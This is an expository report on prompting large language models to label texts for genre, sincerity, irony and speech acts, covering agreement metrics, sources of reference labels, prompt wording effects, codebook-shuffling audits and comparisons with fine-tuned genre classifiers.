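# Large language models as zero-shot annotators of genre, sincerity and speech acts

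## What the labels are and how a label is judged

In zero-shot annotation, a large language model labels texts using a written instruction and a list of labels, but no labelled examples. Social scientists use it for content analysis, which means sorting posts, speeches and articles into categories, a job that teams of trained people used to do by hand. Builders of web corpora can use it to find out what their crawlers have collected. The labels discussed here describe what kind of text something is (news or fiction) and how its writer meant it (sincerely or ironically, as a claim, a joke or a quotation). Anyone who treats human writing as evidence of what people value needs these labels, because the same words can be strong evidence or nearly worthless depending on the kind of text and what the writer meant.

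How strongly a sentence indicates its writer's beliefs depends on context outside the sentence. For example, "Nobody should have to work" in a private diary is fairly good evidence that the diarist believed it at the time. A columnist who writes it in a satire, in the voice of an heir describing his week, probably believes something closer to the opposite, so a count that took the sentence at face value would get her view wrong. When a character in a novel says it, it is little evidence of the novelist's view. When a user types it while playing a revolutionary in a role-play chat, it is perhaps weak evidence of the user's view, since people choose their roles. A reporter who quotes it from a speech at a rally claims only that the speaker said it, so the quote is evidence about the speaker but not about the reporter.

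### Genre, speech act, sincerity and stance

A text's genre is the kind of text it is. In *ChatGPT*, a paper on sorting web pages, Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023) define genre by the author's purpose, the text's function and its conventional form. Corpus linguists often call it register. Genre differs from topic. A page that explains how to install a shower pod is an instruction and a page that praises the same pod is promotion, though the two may share most of their nouns. Many texts fit their genre poorly or have features of several genres.

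A speech act is what a writer does with an utterance, such as asserting, promising, requesting, apologising or complaining. The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, and his student John Searle systematised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of an utterance from its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the same content, but the speaker asks about it in the first, orders it in the second and asserts it in the third. Wording alone does not determine the force, since "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Some speech acts are also indirect. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Can you open the window?", which is literally a question about ability but usually a request. An annotator therefore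 needs context, which for Ma and colleagues includes the time, place and social setting as well as the neighbouring sentences.

Many speech acts express a state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, an apology expresses regret, and a promise expresses an intention. A speech act is sincere if the writer holds the attitude it expresses. On Austin's account, someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to come has still made a promise, though an insincere one, and the other person can hold her to it.

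That case is easy to confuse with fiction, but Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, distinguishes the two. He compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. Both write more or less literally. When Shanahan asserts something, she commits herself to its truth and to believing it, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must not be stating what is already obvious to everyone. If she does not believe it, she is lying. None of these rules binds Murdoch, who is pretending to assert, with no intent to deceive anybody. Searle concludes that no syntactic or semantic property of a text identifies it as fiction, because the author's intention is what makes it fiction. Philosophers still dispute the pretence account. Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, contrast it with a rival view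 on which the author's statement has its own force, which is to prescribe make-believe. The dispute matters little for labelling, since on either view the novelist does not vouch for the sentence.

In this report, speech-act status means whether the writer performs the act in earnest, or jokes, quotes, plays a role or writes for a character. It includes irony. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) treat sarcasm as a form of irony in which the literal and intended meanings differ, often to show contempt. They describe satire more narrowly, as a text that appears to support someone while mocking them. Stance is whether a text is for or against a named target, or neither.

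These labels can vary independently, and most of the problems in later sections come from treating one as a substitute for another. A candidate who writes "Nobody should have to work" to win votes, without believing it, makes a serious but insincere assertion. A novelist who gives her hero her own beliefs is not asserting them, though she holds them. Searle's example "Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market" is serious but figurative, while the first line of a fairy tale is literal but not serious. Different speech acts can express the same stance, as when a complaint about Mondays and a petition for a shorter week both oppose compulsory work. Irony can reverse the stance of the words, so a satirical column that literally opposes work may well defend it. Genre changes the probabilities of the other labels, sometimes considerably, but does not determine them. An opinion page, for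 example, can carry an earnest column beside a satirical one.

### Three kinds of annotator

People who want such labels at scale can get them from human annotators with a codebook (written definitions and rules for when each label applies), a fine-tuned classifier, or a prompted language model, here called the annotator model. Kuzman and colleagues used all three to label genre. Two annotators with a background in linguistics labelled web texts following detailed guidelines and discussed the cases they disagreed on. The fine-tuned classifier was a fairly small model trained for this one task on about 1,700 texts that people had labelled. The February 2023 version of ChatGPT received a one-line definition of genre, nine label names and the text.

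Each method has its own weakness as a measuring instrument. The classifier is cheap to run, but somebody has to label its training texts first, and it learns their mistakes along with their judgments. Human coding is slow and expensive. It is also less thorough than its reputation suggests. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, observes that teams often check their agreement on a subset and then leave each remaining text to one coder, whose reasons typically go unrecorded. The prompted model needs no training texts for the task. But Haman counts the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the output) together as the coder, so a reworded prompt makes a new coder, which has to be scored separately.

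### Scoring with a confusion matrix

Scoring an annotator means comparing its labels with reference labels, which the scorer treats as correct. For example, Oprea and Magdy had Twitter users say which of their own tweets were sarcastic, then had three other people judge each tweet and took the majority vote. The Twitter users' own labels are the reference, and the majority votes are the labels being scored.

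| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Precision is the share of the annotator's positive labels that are correct. The readers called 111 tweets sarcastic and the authors had meant 61 of them that way, so precision is 61/111, or 0.55. Recall is the share of true cases that the annotator finds: 61/87, or 0.70. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

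F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.62. For the label "not sarcastic" the same sums give a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.89.

Two common measures summarize this in one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over the labels and counts every label equally, however rare. Here it is (0.62 + 0.89)/2, or 0.76. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions and computes a single F1 score from them. When every text gets exactly one label and all labels count, it equals plain accuracy, here 383/459, or 0.83. An annotator who called every tweet "not sarcastic" without reading it would score 0.81 on micro-F1, almost as high as the real readers, but only 0.45 on macro-F1. Common labels dominate micro-F1, and in most corpora the labels of interest (satire, fiction, disguised quotation) are rare.

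Kappa tackles the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The authors called 19% of the tweets sarcastic and the readers 24%. Had the two sets of labels been unrelated, they would have coincided on "sarcastic" in 0.19 × 0.24 of cases and on "not sarcastic" in 0.81 × 0.76, about 0.66 in all. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible above chance:

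κ = (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) = 0.51.

The annotator who never reads gets exactly 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also handles more than two annotators and labels that lie on a scale. For this table, alpha is also 0.51. Kuzman and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.67 as acceptable and 0.8 as good. Their two annotators reached 0.71 on genre before they talked.

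All these scores depend on the mix of texts. The readers above found 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. If the prevalence of sarcasm (the share of texts that carry the label) were 2% instead of 19%, the same error rates would lower their precision from 0.55 to about 0.10, because there would be far more non-sarcastic texts for each sarcastic one. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives a larger example, a study of toxicity labels on 1.25 million news comments. A Haiku model from Anthropic caught 65% of the comments that were toxic by the reference labels and flagged 19% of the rest, with a kappa of 0.25. These figures imply that about 8% of the comments were toxic by the reference labels and that only about 22% of the model's flags were right.

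### Where reference labels come from

Swapping the rows and columns of the sarcasm table makes the readers the reference and the authors the annotator. This exchanges precision and recall for each label but leaves F1, kappa and alpha unchanged. None of these calculations depends on who was right about the tweets, so deciding that requires an argument about the reference labels. Researchers take reference labels from four sources.

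The usual standard for judging a label is agreement among readers, whether crowd workers or experts. Agreement shows how a text strikes a given population of readers. For genre, that is close to what the label means, since genre rests on public conventions that competent readers know. Fiction is a harder case because, according to Searle, readers decide whether a work is literature but the author decides whether it is fiction, though readers can usually learn the author's decision from a cover or byline. Agreement also depends on which readers are asked. Oprea and Magdy report earlier work in which Indian and American annotators, given the same tweets, disagreed about sarcasm more across the two nationalities than within either.

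Against this kind of reference a model can beat the very people who made it, with no special insight. Suppose that each text has a typical reading, that there are two labels, and that any one reader arrives at the typical reading 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three then lands on it in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

of cases, because the vote cancels some of the individual slips. A fourth reader will agree with that vote about 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). A model that simply returned the typical reading every time would agree with it 90% of the time. So the model is well ahead of the fourth reader, and nothing about any writer's mind went into the calculation. Real readers' slips are not independent, and a misreading that most of the panel shares will pass into the reference, where a model that shares it gets credit. The fair human baseline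 is one rater against the majority of the others, which *"You" Is Not Toxic* computes with raters drawn at random. Papers that say a model outperforms human annotators often mean something like this, and the claim can be perfectly true.

Writers' own reports of intent are scarcer. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy distinguish intended sarcasm, where a tweet is sarcastic from its author's perspective, from perceived sarcasm, where it is sarcastic from an audience member's. A few datasets hold both kinds of label, including the conversational corpus in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024). Only the writer is in a position to know what was meant, but self-reports can still be wrong. People misremember what they meant, and they may falsely claim to have been sarcastic after an earnest post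 is badly received. Those who volunteer old posts to researchers also may not be typical.

Labels can be checked against an independently known fact about the writer, such as a politician's party. Because that fact does not depend on anyone's reading of the text, it can show that an annotator recovers real information about people. But the writer's beliefs still have to be inferred from it, and party members sometimes write things they do not believe, including as part of their job.

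The newest source of labels is a unanimous vote by several models. Haman kept a post in his benchmark only when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked the remaining labels himself. Unanimity shows that a case is clear to strong models under the stated definitions, which helps test whether a cheap model can do the same work. The method discards borderline texts by design. It also cannot expose errors that all three models share, and models trained on much the same text may well share some. Haman describes his results as agreement with a documented procedure and does not claim parity with trained human coders.

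Of these four, only the writer's report bears directly on sincerity, which is a relation between the words and the writer's state of mind. Readers and juries of models have only the words and some context. That is often enough, since most people are not trying to hide anything. But a competent liar writes so that readers will think she is sincere, and the better she is at it, the more readers will agree on the wrong label and the higher the agreement score will be. A deadpan joke can mislead readers in the same way by accident. For nearly all the text in a large corpus, nobody asked the writer, so an annotator that scores 0.9 on "sincere" against readers' labels has shown that it can recognise writing that looks sincere to readers.

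## How a prompt produces a label and why wording matters

To label a text, a program pastes it into a prompt, sends the prompt to the annotator model and reduces the reply to one label. Several choices about how these steps work can change the label or the score without anyone noticing.

### From instruction to label

A complete prompt for a sincerity label can be quite short:

```
Decide whether the writer of the text below is sincere.

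SINCERE: the writer holds the attitude the words express, such as believing the claim or intending to keep the promise. Tone does not matter, so a flat or rude sentence can be sincere.
INSINCERE: the writer presents the words as meant but does not hold that attitude.
NOT_IN_EARNEST: the writer is joking, being ironic, quoting somebody, playing a role or writing for a character.
UNCLEAR: the text and its context do not settle the question.

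Context: reply on a neighbourhood forum to news of a parking fee.
Text: "Wonderful, another fee. I was worried I'd have money left at
Christmas."

Answer with one label from this list and nothing else:
SINCERE, INSINCERE, NOT_IN_EARNEST, UNCLEAR
Label:
```

The first line is the instruction, and the definitions under it are a short codebook. The list includes NOT_IN_EARNEST because a joke about parking fees is neither sincere nor a lie. The remark about tone is there because "sincere" in everyday use means something close to "heartfelt", which is narrower than the definition here. UNCLEAR lets the model abstain, but it may abstain on the wrong texts.

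Real codebooks are longer, sometimes too long for the prompt. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a party-manifesto codebook with 142 entries. The study kept 49 labels, and most of its prompts included only the 30 entries most similar to the sentence being labeled. Those 30 included the correct label for about 93% of the sentences, so for the other 7% the list contained no correct answer.

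Assembling a prompt from parts can also create contradictions. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, filled fixed templates with text from codebooks. In their template for rating scales, the smallest number means "lowest", but their codebook for approval in EU Council debates uses 1 for full approval and 5 for full disapproval. If the program joined the two as published, the models received both instructions. But the models' ratings agree with the human ones well above chance, so the models probably followed the codebook. Reading one fully assembled prompt before sending thousands is still an easy way to catch such contradictions.

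Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A decoding rule picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. At temperature zero, the output should be the same every time, but *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) found that identical prompts could still produce different labels, to a degree that depended on the model and the prompt.

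Next, a parser looks for a label in the reply. Mishra and colleagues let the model write up to 30 tokens, took whatever followed "Label:", and recorded the answer as invalid if it matched no label on the list. The share of invalid answers depends heavily on the prompt. For Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, it was 16.4% on manifesto sentences when the prompt included labelled examples but no list of labels, and 2.9% when the prompt also included the codebook.

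Constrained decoding prevents invalid answers. Suppose that after "Label:" the model puts a probability of 0.45 on SARCASTIC, 0.40 on NOT_IN_EARNEST and 0.15 on SINCERE. Greedy decoding returns SARCASTIC, which is not on the list (the section on genre has real cases of invented labels). Constrained decoding sets the probability of everything off the list to zero, so it returns NOT_IN_EARNEST, which is a good answer. If SINCERE had been the runner-up, the constraint would have replaced a reasonable but unlisted answer with a wrong one, and the output would not have shown the replacement. The constraint can also change answers that would have been valid without it. When Mishra and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size of Mistral-7B, its scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.04.

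Refusals would tend to cluster on texts about violence, sex or hatred, whereas malformed answers may turn up almost anywhere in a corpus. Dropping the refused texts would therefore bias the sample, and a researcher measuring how much fiction or satire a corpus contains could lose the texts that are hardest to classify. It's better to count refusals separately, check which kinds of text they fall on, and pass those texts to a second model or a person.

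The treatment of invalid answers affects the score as well, sometimes enormously. McLaren and colleagues had models judge whether economic news was positive or negative. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 reached an accuracy of 0.686 and a macro-F1 of 0.069. With two labels those figures can't both be right. They fit together if the scoring program counted every distinct malformed answer as a further label with an F1 of zero. Two real labels averaging 0.69, spread over twenty labels in all, give

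2 × 0.69 / 20 = 0.069.

McLaren and colleagues don't give this explanation, but their results show the same pattern. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter version to reason step by step, its score fell from 0.713 to 0.474, while its accuracy only fell from 0.729 to 0.719. A single spurious third label would produce that drop in score (2 × 0.71 / 3 = 0.47).

### Name, definition or example

A model can reach the right label in several ways. It learns associations with the label's name in training, so it can make a decent guess from the word "sincere" alone. The written definition may refine or contradict those associations. If the prompt includes labelled examples (in which case it is no longer zero-shot), the model can also copy the label of the example most similar to the text. These methods normally lead to the same label, so an accuracy score can't show which one the model used.

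Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions or the usual meanings of its labels by making the two conflict. They took three human-labelled datasets: US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and the manifesto sentences. They shuffled each codebook so that every definition appeared under a different label, but left the wording of the definitions, clarifications and examples unchanged. If the description of a march now appears under "rally" and the text reports a march, a model that follows the codebook answers "rally", while one that follows the usual meaning answers "march". They repeated this with ten different shuffles on 1,000 documents per dataset. Mistral-7B's answers, in percent, were as follows:

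| Dataset | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original mapping | Gave another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Manifesto sentences | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

The codebooks had 8, 12 and 49 labels, so a model that picked labels at random would match the reassigned definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time. Mistral-7B did barely better, except on the protest reports, where it did slightly worse.

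The shuffled definitions still clearly affected the model's answers, although they rarely led it to the label that the codebook called for. On the Pakistani reports, it gave the original label in only a fifth of cases under the shuffled codebook, whereas with the definitions in their proper places its weighted F1 was about 0.55 (weighted F1 averages the labels' scores in proportion to how common each label is).

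Correct definitions help on some tasks. On the Pakistani reports, adding the codebook to a bare list of labels raised weighted F1 by 0.10 for Mistral-7B and 0.11 for Llama-3.3-70B. On the protest reports, it made no reliable difference for either model. This is plausibly because "rally" and "march" mean roughly what they seem to mean, while the Pakistani categories depend partly on who attacked whom, which a label like "terrorism" doesn't specify.

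Fine-tuning made the models more likely to use labels in their original sense even when the prompt reassigned the definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels of each dataset and repeated the shuffles. Agreement with the original labels rose in all 60 comparisons, on average by 8 to 29 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 5 to 19 for Llama-3.1-8B. Agreement with the reassigned definitions fell on the protest reports for both models, and rose reliably in only one of the six combinations, by 2 points. Every fine-tuned model scored better under the normal codebook, so a researcher who looked only at that score would not see that the model had become harder to redirect.

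Adding the labelled training texts most similar to the new text to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.55 to 0.77. But a simple vote among the labels of those same examples, without a language model, recovered between 74% and 93% of the gain on the manifesto and Pakistani data. For example, Mistral-7B gave one manifesto sentence the label of its nearest example, economic growth, when the reference label was market regulation. The sentence, from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves.

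If someone swaps the labels on two categories of example in a prompt, the model's answers tend to swap too. Llama-3.3-70B switched from one label to the other on 71% of the texts it had previously given either label in the manifesto data, 69% in the protest reports and 89% in the Pakistani reports. Adding the correct codebook to the prompt cut this to 9% and 20% on the first two, but only to 79% on the third. Examples can also help a model apply new definitions. Given a fully shuffled codebook, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 against the new mapping when the examples kept the old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they followed the new mapping.

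A researcher may define "sincere" in an unusual way, as the prompt above does by disregarding tone. The audit suggests that the word's everyday meaning could override such a definition, though this evidence is indirect because the audit moved whole definitions between labels and never shifted the boundary of one category. The model might then label a gushing press release sincere and a bored but truthful "the bus leaves at nine" unclear. An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss this, because a model that disregards the definition completely can still score 95% if the everyday and defined senses disagree on 5% of texts.

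A researcher can test the model on texts that fit only one of the two definitions, the usual or the unusual one. A hundred of these, labelled by hand under the unusual definition, would be more informative than a thousand random texts. Adding examples labelled under that definition to the prompt should also help, and a more neutral name for the label might help too. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two definitions in a prompt but left the examples with their old labels, replacing the familiar names with arbitrary identifiers raised Mistral-7B's score against the new definitions from 0.22 to 0.48 on the protest reports. It changed that model's scores little on the other two datasets.

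All the audited models were small or mid-sized open models, and the newest, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from December 2024. In a smaller run with 200 documents and a single shuffle, it followed the reassigned definition in 24.5%, 24.5% and 0% of cases across three datasets and kept the original mapping in 57%, 45% and 49.5%. It did better than Mistral-7B on two of the datasets, but still kept the original mapping more often than it followed the new one on all three. McLaren and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better at overriding a label's usual meaning, so today's strongest models may well follow an unusual definition more often. An easy way to test this is to shuffle the codebook and run a few hundred texts through it.

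### Varying the model, the examples and the style

Many guides to labelling with language models recommend a larger model, a few examples, an expert persona or step-by-step reasoning. McLaren and colleagues tested all of these with open models released between July 2024 and August 2025. Besides the tasks on approval ratings and economic news, the models had to judge how close European Parliament speeches make the effects of climate change seem, and sort speeches from New Zealand's parliament into eight topics.

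The main comparison covered six models, and a different one scored highest on each of the four tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the best model (OpenAI's GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters) scored about 0.16 higher in macro-F1 than the worst (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion), but the six models were within 0.04 of each other in accuracy. Some of that discrepancy is legitimate, since macro-F1 gives rare labels more weight, but some probably comes from the malformed-answer problem.

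The apparent effect of model size also depends on the metric. In the DeepSeek R1 family, macro-F1 peaks at 8 billion parameters, drops sharply at 14 billion and recovers at 70 billion, while average accuracy barely changes, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.65 respectively. McLaren and colleagues point out that the versions descend from two different base models, which may contribute to the macro-F1 pattern. Very small models do perform worse. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters labelled 28% of the economic articles correctly, on a task with two options.

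For changes to the prompt, the scores in the study's appendix give these averages over the 24 pairings of a model with a task:

| Added to the prompt | Mean change in macro-F1 | Range of model averages | Mean change in accuracy | Pairings where accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | +0.001 | −0.04 to +0.05 | −0.018 | 4 of 24 |
| Expert persona | −0.005 | −0.10 to +0.02 | +0.002 | 16 of 24 |
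| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.017 | −0.06 to +0.10 | +0.014 | 17 of 24 |

No addition helps consistently, and the average effects are tiny compared with the swings for single models. On the climate task, adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1's macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.64. On average, examples don't seem to improve F1 and seem to lower accuracy slightly. The largest gain from examples was on the climate task, where DeepSeek R1's F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but its accuracy fell slightly, so the examples may mostly have taught it the answer format. Step-by-step reasoning has the best record, but McLaren and colleagues ran each condition only once and report no confidence intervals, so its average gain of about one point could easily be noise. They also tested the persona and the reasoning only in prompts that already contained examples, so neither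 result carries over directly to zero-shot prompts.

This seems to conflict with the large effect of examples on Mistral-7B. The results probably differ because the researchers chose their examples differently. McLaren and colleagues put the same few examples from the codebook into every prompt, whereas Mishra and colleagues picked the closest matches for each text from thousands of labelled ones. Mishra and colleagues got lower scores with random examples than with the closest matches in all twelve comparisons.

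Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim varied the wording of prompts for the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one task, sorting titles of US congressional bills by policy topic, they tried every combination of label descriptions, clarifying notes and examples. With one title per prompt, GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 0.702 with labels alone, 0.705 with examples and 0.732 with the notes. Across their experiments, the first addition usually produced most of the gain, and further additions sometimes lowered the score.

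The notes contain information that can't be inferred from the label's name or common sense. For instance, this codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but the models kept labeling it as health. Gunes and colleagues wrote the notes partly after seeing such mistakes in small trials, so some of the gain comes from fitting the prompt to these particular models. The standard safeguard against being misled by this is to test the prompt on a held-out set of texts that nobody looks at while revising it.

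Their second task was to decide whether survey answers about the country's most important problem were emotional or neutral, and the results depended heavily on the number of answers per prompt. With descriptions and a note in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% of the emotional answers when given one answer at a time, with a precision of 0.53, but only 43% when given 300 at once, with a precision of 0.84. These figures imply that it labelled about 40% of the answers emotional when it saw them singly and 12% when it saw 300 together, compared with about 24% in the reference labels. The note included an estimate that three quarters of the answers were neutral, which a model can hardly use when it sees a single answer. Weighted F1 was somewhat higher for the large batch, so the score does not reflect the two-thirds drop in the estimated share of emotional answers. Rewording the prompt has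 often failed to correct such biases, as a later section shows.

### Label definitions from 24 papers

In a broader test, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*) took 24 papers from language-technology conferences, most of which had trained a model for some labelling or ranking task, and replaced that model with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev takes a text and a question with a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option. It writes no free text, so its answers don't need parsing. Each question quoted the original paper's label definitions, and Jev got no labelled examples.

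They scored 46 English test sets on each paper's own metric and sorted the results into three groups:

- On 12 test sets Jev matched or beat the paper's method, which they defined as scoring higher or at most half a point lower.
- On 17 it fell short of the paper's method but did at least as well as the language model that the paper had prompted for comparison. Where a paper had no such comparison, reaching 80% of its method's score was enough.
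- On the remaining 17 it fell below both.

Jev succeeded mostly on simple judgments with self-explanatory labels. For example, it scored 87.0 at recognising whether a chatbot had refused a request, compared with 80.4 for the original method. On grading student essays, it scored 20.6 and the original method scored 69.1. Jev replaced the original method on five of the six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300 labels.

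The method Jev is compared with matters even more. Jev matched the paper's method on only four of the 38 test sets where that method had learned from the paper's own labelled data, but on all eight of the others. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a careful definition can replace training data, at least with this model. Jev's success rate also shouldn't be taken as typical of published tasks, since Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases.

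Neither author lists an affiliation with TypeSafe. Šuppa works at Comenius University in Bratislava and at Cisco Systems, and Kopčan at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies. They plan to release their own software for optimising Jev's questions, which gives them some stake in that part of the paper. But the main result is unfavourable to Jev. After correction for multiple tests, it scored significantly below the published score on 30 of the 46 test sets and significantly above it on 8. Models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar results, falling in the same group as Jev (significantly below, significantly above or neither) on 37 to 41 of the 45 test sets they shared.

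Šuppa and Kopčan also assigned a main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. The most common, on 18 test sets, was an annotation convention, meaning a rule that the human annotators followed but the label's name does not convey. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels. Šuppa and Kopčan cite a finding that Jev can follow an option's name over its description. They used a September 2026 version of Jev, so the tendency that Mishra and colleagues found in older open models has evidently not disappeared.

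Unstated conventions may not explain this much. A language model drafted the causes and one author checked them, with a kappa of 0.67. If conventions were the main obstacle, writing them down should remove most of it, but adding sentences that state them raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. The fully optimised questions, which a search procedure had rewritten using labelled data, raised scores by 14.4 points. Perhaps many conventions are too fiddly to fit in a sentence. It's also possible that the annotators never had a clear rule and the trained classifiers picked up regularities that nobody could have written down.

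In 13 configurations where Šuppa and Kopčan allowed 500 training labels and a validation set, the optimised questions closed a median of 72% of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the paper's method. Small classifiers trained on the same labels closed 59%, and a fine-tuned open model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. Fine-tuning ties a model to the habits behind its training labels, as Mishra and colleagues observed. This helps if those habits are right, but it is a nuisance if the researcher has just redefined the category.

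For sincerity, the conventions might cover how to label "thanks in advance", a company's "we are thrilled to announce", or a question that expects no answer. If the annotators agreed on these conventions in conversation but never wrote them down, the prompt writer has to ask them or infer the conventions from their labels.

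## Genre and fiction

Genre is harder to label than topic. A few keywords usually show what a text is about, but its genre depends on its purpose and form, and evidence of those can be spread over the whole text. For example, a page may spend six paragraphs explaining how damp gets into walls, then offer a free survey in the seventh, which suggests that its purpose is promotion. *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* (2023), a larger study by the three researchers who wrote the ChatGPT paper, cites accuracies of up to 0.99 for trained classifiers on topic. Similar classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.76 in micro-F1 on genre in two established sets of web texts.

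Some web texts have no discernible purpose, and others mix several. A mountain guide's blog post might tell the story of a climb, recommend a brand of boots and end with a booking form. Because each text gets only one label, one careful reader could call the post opinion and another could call it promotion without either misreading it.

The modest alpha of 0.71 mentioned earlier measures agreement between the human annotators of GINCO, a set of about 1,000 Slovenian web texts. These annotators chose among 24 categories, while the tests below use eight or nine broader ones, which should remove some of the finer disagreements. So 0.71 is not a ceiling on model scores. Broader labels help classifiers too. On nearly the same Slovenian texts, a classifier with nine labels scored 14 points higher in micro-F1 and 25 points higher in macro-F1 than one with 17.

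### ChatGPT against a trained classifier

In early 2023, Kuzman and colleagues compared ChatGPT with X-GENRE, the fine-tuned classifier described earlier, on 100 random English web texts and 100 Slovenian ones. The English texts came from a source that was new to X-GENRE. The Slovenian texts came from GINCO, which had also supplied part of X-GENRE's training data, but X-GENRE had not been trained on these texts. Later that year, the larger study ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the full English set of 272 texts. The researchers' *AGILE Automatic Genre Identification Benchmark* lists the scores.

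| Test texts | Annotator | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 English | ChatGPT | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| | X-GENRE | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 100 Slovenian | ChatGPT, English prompt | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | ChatGPT, Slovenian prompt | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| | X-GENRE | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 272 English | GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| | X-GENRE | 0.68 | 0.69 |

ChatGPT's win on the 100 English texts was weak evidence that large annotation campaigns had become redundant, a possibility Kuzman and colleagues raised because of it. ChatGPT was right and X-GENRE wrong on 18 texts, and the reverse happened on 13. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time. The scoring also slightly favoured ChatGPT, because it sometimes named two genres and Kuzman and colleagues gave it credit if either was correct.

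On the full English set the order reversed, but those differences aren't statistically significant either. Most of the macro-F1 gap between X-GENRE (0.69) and GPT-4 (0.55) could come from one text. The set contains a single legal text, and macro-F1 gives each of the eight or nine labels equal weight, so the gap could be large if one model got that text right and the other got it wrong. On English texts from a new source, the prompted models of 2023 and the trained classifier were roughly level.

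ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, so it's unclear why GPT-3.5 did worse through the programming interface than ChatGPT had done on the website. The larger study suggests that the model versions or the settings differed. It also gave the GPT models only the first 200 words of each text, while the English texts average almost 390 words. That is a handicap if a clue to the genre, such as a booking form, comes at the end, though classifiers like X-GENRE also cut texts off, usually after 512 tokens.

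ChatGPT did as well on Slovenian texts as on English ones when the prompt was in English, despite how little Slovenian there is on the web. Translating the prompt into Slovenian lowered its score on the same Slovenian texts by seven points. The translation also changed the names of the labels, which may have contributed to the drop as much as the language of the instruction did.

The two annotators made rather different mistakes. At least one was right on 85 of the 100 English texts, so combining them could help if there were a way to know which to trust. About five of the 13 texts that only X-GENRE got right were opinion pieces. That is far too few to generalise from, but a researcher looking for evidence of people's values would particularly want to find opinion pieces.

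### Inside and outside the training distribution

X-GENRE scores 0.91 on test texts from the same collection as its training data (inside the training distribution) and 0.67 on texts from elsewhere (outside it). If most of the news in a training set comes from three websites that open every article with a city and a date, a classifier trained on it will learn some patterns that are common to news in general and some that are specific to those sites. Both kinds help it label other texts from the same collection, but only the general ones help with texts from elsewhere. The second score is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to label a new web corpus.

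X-GENRE scored 0.80 in micro-F1 on the 592 test texts from its own mixed English and Slovenian dataset and 0.68 on the 272 English texts. An older type of classifier that uses word frequencies fell further, from about 0.65 to 0.49. GPT-4, which had no training set for this task, fell least, from 0.70 to 0.65.

In-distribution tests can also be easier because of how researchers build the dataset. X-GENRE combines three earlier collections with different label schemes. The researchers removed texts whose genre is hard to identify when they dropped categories that didn't map cleanly onto a common scheme and, from one collection, texts with more than one label.

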